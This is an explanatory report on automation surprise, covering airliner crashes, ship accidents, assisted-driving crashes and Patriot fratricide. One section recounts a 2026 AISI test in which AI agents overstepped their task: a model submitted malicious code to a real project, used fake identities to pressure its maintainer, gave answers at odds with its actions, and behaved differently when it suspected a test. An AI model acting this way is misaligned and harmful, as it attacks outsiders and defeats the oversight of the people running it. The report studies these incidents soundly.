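| Time | Event | Stabiliser setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Stall warning begins as the nose lifts off the runway | |
| 1:58 | Flaps fully up; automatic nose-down trim for about ten seconds | 6.1 to 3.8 |
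| 2:06 | Captain asks for the flaps to go out again, then trims nose up | Back to 4.7 |
| 4:52 | Flaps fully up again; MCAS starts within the same second | |
| 4:52 to 10:08 | MCAS activates 21 times, and the crew trims against it | Mostly between 5 and 6 after each correction |
| 10:13 | Captain asks the first officer to take over | |
| 10:25 | Automatic nose-down trim for eight seconds; first officer corrects for one | 5.4 to 3.4, then 3.5 |
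| 10:58 | First officer says that the aircraft is flying down | 1.3 |
| 11:08 | MCAS activates for four seconds | 0.3 |
| 11:19 | Recording ends | |

All 189 people on board died. The crew had known that something was wrong for more than 11 minutes, far longer than the pilots at Amsterdam or San Francisco. But the faulty sensor had also set off the stall warning and made the captain's speed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. The first officer spent much of the flight finding and then reading aloud the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which addressed one symptom of the fault but not the immediate danger, the stabiliser.

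The crew had unknowingly disabled MCAS by extending the flaps, and it stayed off for more than two and a half minutes. They then retracted the flaps again, and the voice recorder picked up no discussion of doing so. Pilots who knew that MCAS worked only with the flaps up would have had a strong reason to leave them extended.

The safety assumption about trimming held while the captain was flying but failed within a minute of the first officer taking over. During the 21 activations, MCAS moved the nose down for about 96 seconds in total. The crew, mostly the captain, trimmed nose up for about two minutes and kept the aircraft roughly level. After taking over, the first officer trimmed nose up for about ten seconds, against more than 23 seconds of nose-down movement. By the end, he was pulling on the column with a force of 93 pounds. KNKT's account of the flight doesn't mention the captain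 explaining how much trimming the aircraft had needed.

Boeing had intended the MAX to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which about 20 per cent of airlines had bought but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it didn't affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020. The alert wouldn't have mentioned MCAS or given the pilots instructions, so it might not have saved the flight. But it could have helped the previous crew and the mechanics in Jakarta identify the faulty sensor the night before.

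### Ethiopian Airlines 302

By the time of the second crash, Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS, which it did after the Lion Air accident. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators around the world ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions for dealing with unwanted stabiliser movement, but didn't require formal training. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

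Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau blamed the crash on repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, caused by a false angle-of-attack reading (*Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ*, 2022). It criticised the reliance on a single sensor and called the system's activation "unrecoverable", in a passage quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*.

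US investigators rejected part of this. They thought the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in place at the time. The NTSB also called the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had supplied the information. It said that something, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off the sensor. French investigators joined in the criticism, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023).

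The two positions are partly compatible. A procedure can work when a crew carries it out correctly and still be too difficult to rely on when the aircraft is shaking, giving several warnings and pushing its nose down. Practising the situation may help pilots more than reading about it, but one accident can't show how much difference training would have made.

### Faulty sensors and basic flying

On Asiana 214, the pilot's own selections switched off speed control, so bad sensors can't explain that accident. They are only part of the explanation for Turkish Airlines 1951. The Dutch Safety Board found 148 false altimeter readings in ten months of that aircraft's flight data. The flight recorder covered only ten flights, and the automatic throttle had wrongly entered its landing mode on two of them before the accident. Neither crew had reported it, because the problem didn't recur on the return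 flight or they couldn't reproduce it on the ground.

In 2004, Boeing had reviewed two cases in which the same mode engaged at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It concluded from statistics and simulator tests that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots would have enough warning to step in. That conclusion was reasonable for any single flight. But Boeing later estimated that in 2008 alone, 737s of this generation had 456 false altimeter readings with no failure warning, more than one a day. Few of them affected the throttle, but with so many false readings, one that did would eventually happen to a crew too busy to notice.

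Boeing later introduced software that compared the two altimeters. It couldn't be installed on about 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, and tests after the accident showed that it didn't always prevent the unwanted mode. By then there were eight certified versions of the software, and they didn't all respond to a false height in the same way. A pilot who had learned how one aircraft behaved could therefore be wrong about another, as with the three software versions that Sarter and Woods found at one airline.

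The objection that these pilots failed at basic flying is harder to answer. At Amsterdam, the aircraft flew too slowly for 24 seconds before the stall warning, and none of the three pilots noticed. The captain should also have abandoned the landing at 1,000 feet, because the crew hadn't finished preparing the aircraft. At San Francisco, the pilots could see the runway and lights beside it that showed they were too low. The NTSB listed the crew's mismanagement of the descent first in its probable cause, and the complexity of the automation only as a contributing factor.

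Bramble, an NTSB investigator, told the Flight Safety Foundation that the statement listed four failures by the crew in chronological order. The order is therefore not a ranking by importance. Bramble added a fifth failure that the statement only implied, that the crew did not detect the pilot's error, and thought it important for explaining the others. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring of speed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation.

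Better flying could probably have saved the aircraft at Amsterdam and San Francisco, and the crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the evening before it crashed did land safely. But pilots who control the thrust themselves know that the speed will fall if they leave the engines at idle, while the crews at Amsterdam and San Francisco had reason to think that the automatic throttle was maintaining it. The automation was much of the reason they got into danger, though they failed to escape because of poor monitoring.

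### A sensor, a pilot's hand and an unknown function

All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions for surprise were present at Amsterdam and on the Lion Air flight. The San Francisco accident only partly met the condition that the automation acts without a recent instruction.

| | Turkish Airlines 1951 | Asiana 214 | Lion Air 610 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggered the behaviour | False height, once the crew had left altitude hold | Pilot pulling the levers to idle | False angle of attack, once the flaps were up |
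| Did the machine act without a recent instruction? | Yes, nobody had asked for idle thrust | Partly; HOLD followed directly from the pilot's action | Yes, repeatedly |
| Gap in the mental model | Pilots' manuals left out the link between altimeter and throttle | Pilot misunderstood a poorly described mode | Manual and training left out MCAS |
| Feedback | "RETARD" on both displays | Mode change that none of the three pilots noted | Moving trim wheels and a heavy column, but no alert that identified the cause |
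| Time after detection | 15 seconds | About 10 seconds | 11 minutes after the first warning, 21 seconds after the first officer noticed the dive |

A pilot whose own action changes the mode has a reason to check the display. The Turkish crew had no such prompt, because the aircraft was descending as they had commanded and the throttle changed mode in response to a reading that they believed affected only the captain's altimeter. Training could have corrected the Asiana pilot's misunderstanding, since HOLD was a known feature, but more training from the existing manuals wouldn't have helped the Turkish crew. The manuals didn't say that the altimeter reading could also change the throttle's mode.

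A function that pilots have never heard of is worse still, since they can't look for it on a display or find it in a checklist. Yet the crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft to Jakarta stopped MCAS without knowing what it was, because the cut-out switches remove power from the stabiliser's motor regardless of what is commanding it. An operator who has a control like this doesn't need to diagnose the problem first. Pulling back on the column used to give pilots another such control, until Boeing disabled this for MCAS. At Amsterdam, the first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, which was the most obvious control to try, but the automatic throttle pulled them back.

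## Two ships: the Royal Majesty and the USS John S. McCain

Ship crews usually have more time than aircrews to deal with a problem. The cruise ship Royal Majesty sailed for more than 33 hours after its navigation system lost its satellite signal, and ran aground before its officers noticed the loss. On the destroyer USS John S. McCain, the helmsman realised within about 20 seconds that the ship wasn't responding to him, but nobody on the bridge worked out why before it collided with a tanker three minutes later.

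### A loose cable on the Royal Majesty

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next day it grounded on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) found that the ship was about 17 miles west of where its officers thought it was.

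The cable to the GPS antenna ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where crew members sometimes walked. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable came loose at the connector. The receiver briefly regained the satellite signal, then lost it for good at 13:11. It switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position and its speed and heading since then. This estimate did not account for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west-south-west. The error reached 17 miles in 33 hours, an average drift of about half a knot.

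When the receiver changed mode, it chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm. From then on it showed "SOL", meaning it had no satellite position, and "DR", for dead reckoning, in very small letters on a screen three inches high. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. It had a connection for a loud external alarm, but the installer hadn't connected one. The officers all knew what the letters meant. They all testified that they hadn't seen them, although they read the ship's coordinates off the same screen every hour.

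A logging machine at the back of the bridge also recorded the failure. While the ship steered a steady 336 degrees, the machine recorded courses of 197 and 0 degrees, and continued to do so all the way to Boston. The data were available but very hard to notice.

### Why the autopilot accepted the position

When the receiver was using dead reckoning, it marked its data as invalid but still labelled them as GPS data. The autopilot's manufacturer, STN Atlas, hadn't programmed it to check for the invalid mark. Its designers expected a GPS receiver that had lost its satellite signal to send blank fields, stop transmitting or keep repeating the same position. The industry standard for these messages didn't specify how a receiver of this kind should report a switch to dead reckoning, so each manufacturer made its own assumption. The NTSB thought STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to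 check the mark, because the company claimed its equipment was compatible with the standard.

As another safeguard, the autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. This was a useful check while the receiver was using satellites, because the two positions came from independent sources. Once the cable came loose, the receiver and the autopilot both calculated the position from the same speed and compass readings, so their results agreed however far the ship drifted.

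On earlier voyages, poor satellite reception had made the position jump about, which moved the map on the radar screen and usually set off this alarm. The officers had learned to treat a steady map and a silent alarm as signs that GPS was working. Wiener and Curry had warned in 1980 that people can start using a backup warning as their main source of information, and the NTSB thought this had happened here.

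### Checks that confirmed the wrong position

Every hour, the officer on watch plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, as the captain required. The captain also visited the bridge to compare the chart with the electronic map. But both used positions from the same GPS receiver, so they were bound to agree.

The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which worked out its position from radio stations on land and showed the correct position after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00, and that the positions they showed were about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because a drift of half a knot would have put the ship about 14 miles off its track by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers weren't deliberately cross-checking the receivers.

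At 18:45, the chief officer detected an object on the radar at the time, bearing and distance he expected for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, 15 miles from the entrance buoy. He could not identify it by eye because of glare from the setting sun. When the master asked about the entrance buoy, the chief officer replied that the ship had passed it.

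The second officer took over at 20:00 and never saw the next buoy. He told the master he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might have missed it. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, which were on Nantucket, and finally blue and white water straight ahead. He acknowledged each report but did nothing. He had also reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. At 12 miles, it would have shown the island. The depth alarm was still at zero, its harbour setting. At its usual setting of three metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

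The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, along with poor training and poor design, and described the officers as "sailing the map display". The way the second officer explained away the missing buoy also fits the sensemaking account. On either account, plotting the position more often would not have helped, because the chart, the map and the position alarm all depended on one receiver or on the instruments that fed it. To discover the error, the officers needed information from another source, such as the Loran-C, the depth of the water or their own lookouts.

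### How the John S. McCain lost its steering without losing it

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC while overtaking it in the crowded Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten of the destroyer's sailors and injured 48.

The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* include a detailed timeline. The helmsman was struggling to hold the course while also adjusting the throttles, so the commanding officer ordered the watch team to leave the steering with the helmsman and give the throttles to a sailor at the next seat, the "lee helm". When the crew carried out the order, they moved the steering to the lee helm as well. "Aft steering", in the table below, is a separate control station towards the stern.

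| Time | Event | Station with steering | Rate of turn to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | Lee helm takes control of steering; rudder moves to the centre | Lee helm | |
| 05:20:47 | Lee helm takes control of the left propeller | Lee helm | |
| About 05:21 | Helmsman reports a loss of steering | Lee helm | 0.26° a second |
| 05:22:04 | Lee helm takes control of the right propeller | Lee helm | About 0.25° |
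| 05:22:07 | Left propeller slows, right one does not | Lee helm | |
| 05:22:40 | Ship is still making 16.6 knots | Lee helm | 0.41° |
| 05:23:01 | Aft steering takes control | Aft steering | About 0.5° |
| 05:23:16 | Helmsman's station takes control back | Helm | |
| 05:23:24 | Both propellers are at the same setting | Helm | 0.54° |
| 05:23:27 | Aft steering takes control again | Aft steering | |
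| 05:23:44 | Right rudder has nearly stopped the turn | Aft steering | 0.04° |
| 05:23:58 | Collision | Aft steering | |

The helmsman had been holding the rudder one to four degrees to the right to counteract a current. When the rudder moved to the centre, the ship began to swing left, towards the tanker. The helmsman's controls no longer had any effect, so it seemed to him that the steering had failed. The ship could still be steered from the lee helm, but the sailor sitting there didn't know that.

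The officers accepted the helmsman's report and responded as if the machinery had broken down. They ordered him to switch to the reserve steering units and sent sailors to aft steering. Neither measure dealt with the actual problem, which was that the helmsman's station no longer had control.

Then the commanding officer ordered the ship to slow down. The two throttles were no longer "ganged", or linked to move together, and the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller. It dropped to 44 revolutions a minute while the right one continued at 87, which pushed the bow further to the left. This probably made the ship turn faster. According to the Navy's figures, its course changed by about 13 degrees between 05:21 and 05:22:04, and by almost 22 degrees in the next 56 seconds, before aft steering took control.

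When aft steering took over, the sailor there didn't first check the rudder setting on the console, which was 33 degrees to the left and made the turn worse. By the time the crew had applied right rudder and stopped the swing, the destroyer was in front of the tanker.

### Thirty-three hours and three minutes

The Royal Majesty's officers had far longer than the John S. McCain's crew to detect their problem, but little more time to act once they noticed something wrong. At about 22:20, five minutes before it grounded, the Royal Majesty suddenly veered left, then sharply right. The second officer switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on a second radar, saw how close Nantucket was and ordered a hard right turn, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could carry out the order. The John S. McCain's crew had about three minutes between their helmsman's report and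 the collision.

The slow drift gave the officers many chances to find the error, but it also made the error easy to miss. Near Bermuda, the GPS and Loran-C positions normally differed by half a mile to a mile, and at half a knot the ship would have taken one to two hours to drift that far. By the next afternoon, the error would have been obvious to anyone who compared the two positions. A slow process therefore helps only if people keep checking it against an independent source.

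The destroyer's crew noticed a problem almost at once, but their first explanation was wrong and they had little time to find another. Even so, the NTSB concluded that they could still have avoided the tanker 30 seconds before the collision, according to the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'*.

The crew of the John S. McCain also had an emergency button on the bridge console that returned steering to manual control there. Like the stabiliser cut-out switches on the 737 MAX, it would have worked without a correct diagnosis, but the crew had to know what it did. The NTSB found that pressing it would have restored control and probably prevented the collision, according to findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. The crew didn't press it. According to Professional Mariner, they thought it sent steering to the aft station.

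### A surprise without an autonomous machine

People made every decision about the destroyer's course and speed and moved every control. The steering system still produced an automation surprise, because the ship didn't respond as the helmsman expected.

The choice of which station has control is a kind of mode, since it determines whether an input at the helm moves the rudder. The mode changed without any action by the helmsman, probably because of an input by the sailor beside him, who was trying to take over the throttles. When several people share a system, an instruction from one can surprise another in the same way as an indirect mode change. Requiring a person to choose every action, as with a semi-autonomous weapon, therefore doesn't by itself prevent surprises.

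The accidental transfer was possible because the steering was in backup manual mode, which the commanding officer had ordered about 45 minutes before the collision. The NTSB's summary, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, lists the mode as a contributing factor because it allowed crew at one station to take control of the steering unilaterally.

The touch screen made the throttle problem harder to notice. Control of each propeller had to be transferred separately, which the NTSB, quoted in Task & Purpose, called "unnecessarily complex". A pair of physical levers would have let the lee helmsman see and feel that one was further forward than the other. The bridge team wasn't watching how the lee helmsman carried out orders, so nobody else saw the mismatch. The executive officer, the ship's second in command, noticed only that the ship was slowing less than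 expected.

Several of the sailors on watch were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, which had a different steering system, and the US Navy found that they hadn't had enough training on the McCain's. The senior officer responsible for training standards didn't understand the general procedure for moving steering between consoles, and the written procedures on the bridge didn't describe the steps. The NTSB also found that the watch team, especially the lee helmsman, were acutely fatigued.

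The two investigations emphasized different causes. The Navy attributed the collision to the crew's loss of situational awareness, failure to follow the navigation rules and poor knowledge of the controls. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to poor training and procedures, and its findings also covered the design of the touch screen. *Machine Failing* traces the problem further back, to a procurement process that consults the users of military software too late to change its design.

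### The return to physical throttles

In 2019 the Navy decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers. Sailors had overwhelmingly said they preferred them to touch screens, according to Professional Mariner's *Navy reverting to physical throttles on destroyers after McCain collision*. The first installation was due in the summer of 2020. Fierce Sensors' *Navy ditches modern touchscreen helm control for physical throttle in some destroyers* named the first two ships as DDG-61, already in service, and DDG-128, a new ship.

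The change has taken years. In May 2023, sailors from the USS Fitzgerald were training on the physical throttles at a Navy laboratory in Philadelphia (Sullivan, 2023, *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*). The shipbuilder HII delivered the destroyer Ted Stevens (DDG-128) only at the end of 2025 (ASDNews, 2025, *HII Delivers Destroyer Ted Stevens (DDG 128) to US Navy*).

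Physical throttles would have made it easier to notice that the two propellers were at different settings, but they wouldn't have prevented the accidental transfer of steering that started the turn. To prevent such transfers, the NTSB recommended that destroyers with this bridge system use its computer-assisted steering modes except in an emergency, Naval Technology reported. This would keep crews out of backup manual mode in normal operation, but a crew that switched to it in an emergency could still transfer steering by accident, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

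## Systems trained on data: assisted driving and AI agents

Investigators of the John S. McCain collision could establish which station controlled the steering at any second because the ship had a fixed set of stations and engineers had written the rules for moving control between them. The behaviour of a system trained on data comes from a very large number of numerical settings instead of written rules. A training program adjusts these settings until the system's outputs match a set of examples or score well on a set of tasks. Few of the settings correspond to anything an operator would recognise as a mode, so designers may have nothing to display that would tell the operator what the system will do next. Rushby's method has the same problem because it requires a list of the machine's states and the events that change them.

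Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, argue that AI components can add new capabilities but make a system difficult to reason about. Several of the questions they suggest designers ask are relevant to surprise. One is how much the system's response varies when it gets the same input repeatedly. An autopilot in the same mode with the same inputs should do the same thing every time, which lets pilots learn from experience, but many language models randomise their outputs by design. Another is how much the output changes after a small change in the input.

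This kind of instability also occurs in simple machines. Larwood and colleagues give the example of a light that is green when a reading is above 50 per cent and red otherwise, so it flickers when the reading hovers around 50. An engineer can find that threshold and fix it, but the thresholds in a trained system may be unknown.

Software updates add to the difficulty because they can change a system's behaviour without changing its controls or displays. Airliners also came with different software versions, but engineers could list the differences. The developer of a trained system can measure how a new version performs on chosen tests, but can't list every change in its behaviour.

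### What the car is handling

Cars with partial automation steer and control their own speed, while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. The dashboard shows a small number of modes, but the car's behavior in each one depends on software that interprets camera and radar data. Manufacturers usually train at least part of that software on examples. A driver can therefore be wrong about which mode is on, or about what the car can handle in that mode.

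*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* is a 2026 simulator study in which drivers reported how well they understood such a car. They drove a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, once by hand and eight times with automation, in two different modes. After the automated drives, they rated statements, including one about whether they had "sufficient understanding" of the vehicle's behaviour. Researchers can't detect mode confusion from such ratings alone, because a confused driver may feel sure. They have to compare what the driver believes with what the car is doing at that moment.

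One crash shows that a driver can respond correctly to a change of mode and still have badly lost track of what the car is doing. On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, and the Honda's driver died. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that the Ford was travelling at about 75 mph with its partial automation system, BlueCruise, in hands-free mode. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car itself braked or steered away.

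BlueCruise has a hands-free mode for certain mapped highways and a hands-required mode for other roads, each with its own icon. It can also make indirect mode changes, such as switching to hands-required mode when the driver accelerates past 80 mph. Earlier in the trip, it had twice switched from hands-free to hands-required and displayed an alert. Both times, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel within two seconds.

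The icons didn't distinguish between speeds above and below 65 mph, although the car's behaviour changed at that speed too. The cruise control could slow down for a vehicle that the sensors had never detected moving, but only below 65. Ford set this limit as a written rule because the sensing software was unreliable at long range. The sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle, and the car would then brake for no reason.

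A driver who had often felt the car slow for stationary traffic in town could reasonably expect the same on an open highway. The owner's manual didn't mention the 65 mph cut-off. Automatic emergency braking was a separate system without that cut-off, but it needed high confidence from the radar and camera together. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle in such conditions.

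The NTSB blamed distraction and overreliance rather than confusion about the system. The driver had owned the car since it was new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles and showed knowledge of BlueCruise when speaking to Ford after the crash. But the investigators didn't interview him, and he could have been familiar with the system without knowing about a limit missing from the manual. The crash is only a possible automation surprise because it isn't known whether he expected the car to brake.

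There is good evidence that the Ford driver relied too much on the automation. At the Ford's speed, he would have had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds, and another driver had swerved around it shortly before. He was looking at the navigation screen for directions to a charging station. The car had warned him twice to watch the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact, and his last glance ahead lasted 0.2 seconds.

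A glance that short was enough to reset the car's distraction timer, which issued a warning only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds. During the last five seconds, the monitoring system therefore classified the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. The driver failed to supervise the car, and the monitoring system failed to detect this. The NTSB recommended that Ford's system also count short distractions that add up over time.

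In a second crash eight days later, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stopped cars in a Philadelphia work zone and killed their drivers. This crash is weaker evidence of automation surprise, because the Mach-E driver was impaired by alcohol, probably using a phone and travelling about 27 mph over the speed limit. Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KTVZ reported, but that finding doesn't rule out automation surprise.

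Car crash investigators also have less information than airliner crash investigators. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded what the sensors detected recorded nothing about the crash, and no US regulation required it to. Ford learned of the crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum. Both cars were still running the software installed at the factory, so an update can't explain either crash.

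### What the staff of the AI Security Institute expected

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, usually without a person approving each one. Users instruct it in ordinary language and have no modes to memorise. They still need to predict what it will do, and may be too quick to assume that it will respect the limits a sensible employee would.

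The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, made an assumption of this kind in July 2026, when it tested how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge by finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI had switched off some of the developers' safety filters and given the agents internet access, as was then its normal practice. According to its *Incident Report*, published that August, staff expected the agents to use the internet to download tools, but not to take action against real people.

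AISI hadn't told the agents to stay away from outsiders. It said such instructions hadn't previously seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and said it had been too slow to revisit that judgement.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. It then created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence that the incident caused harm.

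### Three days before anyone noticed

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a testing system. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and soon found the malicious code. They had stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

Like the MD-88 captain, the staff learned of the problem from its effects. The agent's actions and written reasoning were on record, but observability was low because AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran.

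A review of all 122 runs found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions in a single run. Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the other 34 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action. If the runs had been independent, a supervisor who watched five at random would have had about a 31 per cent chance, or (34/43)^5, of seeing no unsanctioned action. A supervisor who saw none could easily have concluded that the agent stayed within its task. The runs weren't fully independent, though, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. An agent's behaviour could therefore depend on something outside its own run.

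Some of the variation arose because AISI had set up the task wrongly in a number of runs, giving the agent reason to conclude that it couldn't succeed without exceeding its limits. But the unsanctioned behaviour also occurred in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

Discovery can take much longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other tests in which its models gained access to outsiders' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The surprise began with a false belief about the machine's surroundings, much as the Royal Majesty's officers were wrong about their antenna. Anthropic didn't find one incident from January 2026 until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, had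 missed the relevant set. It then extended the search to about 481 million records, far more than people could read, and used a model to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged.

### What the replays showed

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident offline for AISI to find out whether this was an honest mistake.

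Agents on long tasks periodically condense their earlier work into a summary and continue from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and corrected the parts that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With each version of the summary, they either let the model continue while another program imitated the outside world's responses, or asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

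With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But when it continued the task, it went on attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. The AISI researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued the attack in three of 25 runs, and they found it concerning that the number wasn't zero. The drop also suggests that an explicit prohibition affected the model's behaviour far more than the facts that made the prohibition necessary.

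These replays tested whether a supervisor could learn what an agent will do by asking it, though not how well people can predict an agent. The answers were a poor guide. When a pilot reads "RETARD" on the display, the automatic throttle is in that mode, even if the pilot doesn't understand what follows. But a supervisor who asked Mythos 5 about the attack, as one might do early on, could have received a correct and reassuring answer from a model that would carry on attacking.

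Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

The model's written reasoning, which the researchers could read in full, is another possible source of warning. It was essential to the investigation, but Järviniemi and colleagues found reasoning about possible harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers about whether he was real, it cited a file that developers commonly use to guide AI coding assistants. All the bad reasons the researchers identified favoured continuing the attack, so they suspect "motivated reasoning" rather than an honest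 mistake.

They suggest training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish a task, but they had little information about the training, so this remains a hypothesis. Boeing could explain why it had added HOLD to the 777's automatic throttle, but nobody designed Mythos 5 to attack strangers, and even specialists can only suggest why it did.

### A new version can behave very differently

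The same researchers ran eight models through 100 other simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. The Mythos and Opus models are Anthropic's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
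| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |

Someone who had used GPT-5.5 for this work would have had no reason to expect an attack from either of the later OpenAI models, and would have been wrong about both. Someone used to Mythos 5 would have made the opposite mistake. Neither user would have seen any sign of the change when giving the model a task.

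The improvement in Anthropic's later models may be smaller than it looks. They flagged the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs, and models that flag this possibility generally don't attack. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because its output described its tools' responses as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its behaviour in tests is a poor basis for a mental model of what it will do elsewhere.

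All of these results come from cybersecurity challenges with safety filters switched off, so they don't show how often the models would do such things in ordinary use.

### How far this is an automation surprise

The July incident meets the definition because the agent acted contrary to what its operators expected. It also meets all of Woods and Sarter's conditions. The agent worked for long periods without new instructions, the staff had an inaccurate idea of what it would do, and they received little feedback while it worked.

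But the definition leaves out the most serious part of the incident, which was that the agent deceived people to complete a task. A better understanding of altitude capture could have prevented the MD-88's overshoot without any change to the autopilot. If AISI's staff had predicted the attack, they could have blocked the internet connection, but they would still have had an agent that deceives people. Better mental models and displays can help people contain such an agent, but they don't correct its behaviour.

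The software developer Simon Willison called the behaviour "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the filters. It still surprised the people running the test, but his reaction suggests that some of what they needed to know was available beforehand.

AISI has since begun introducing real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Its incident report concludes that containment should not depend on a model's compliance. Like the stabiliser cut-out switches on the 737 MAX, such limits can work even when operators don't understand what the machine is doing. Shutting down the runs didn't require that understanding either, but it couldn't undo what the agent had already done. AISI had to ask GitHub, which hosted the software project, to help remove what the agent had left there and notify the people it had contacted.

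## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Attacks on one's own or allied forces are called fratricide, or friendly fire. A crew that launches a missile by mistake has only seconds to stop it.

### From a radar track to a launch

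A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where in 2003 two soldiers sat side by side watching radar screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

The radar picks up an object and follows it. The computer then classifies this "track" by its flight path and other characteristics. It might be an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery. In a process called identification friend or foe (IFF), the system also sends out a coded radio signal, and equipment aboard friendly aircraft replies automatically. Missiles don't reply, so the lack of a reply counts towards classifying a track as a hostile missile.

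In semi-automatic mode, Patriot then fires only if an operator authorises it, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls an engineer at the main contractor telling him that they had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a missile defence system that the US deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission to begin, the computer would run most of the battle. This was reasonable because the attack would be enormous and people would accept a high risk of error.

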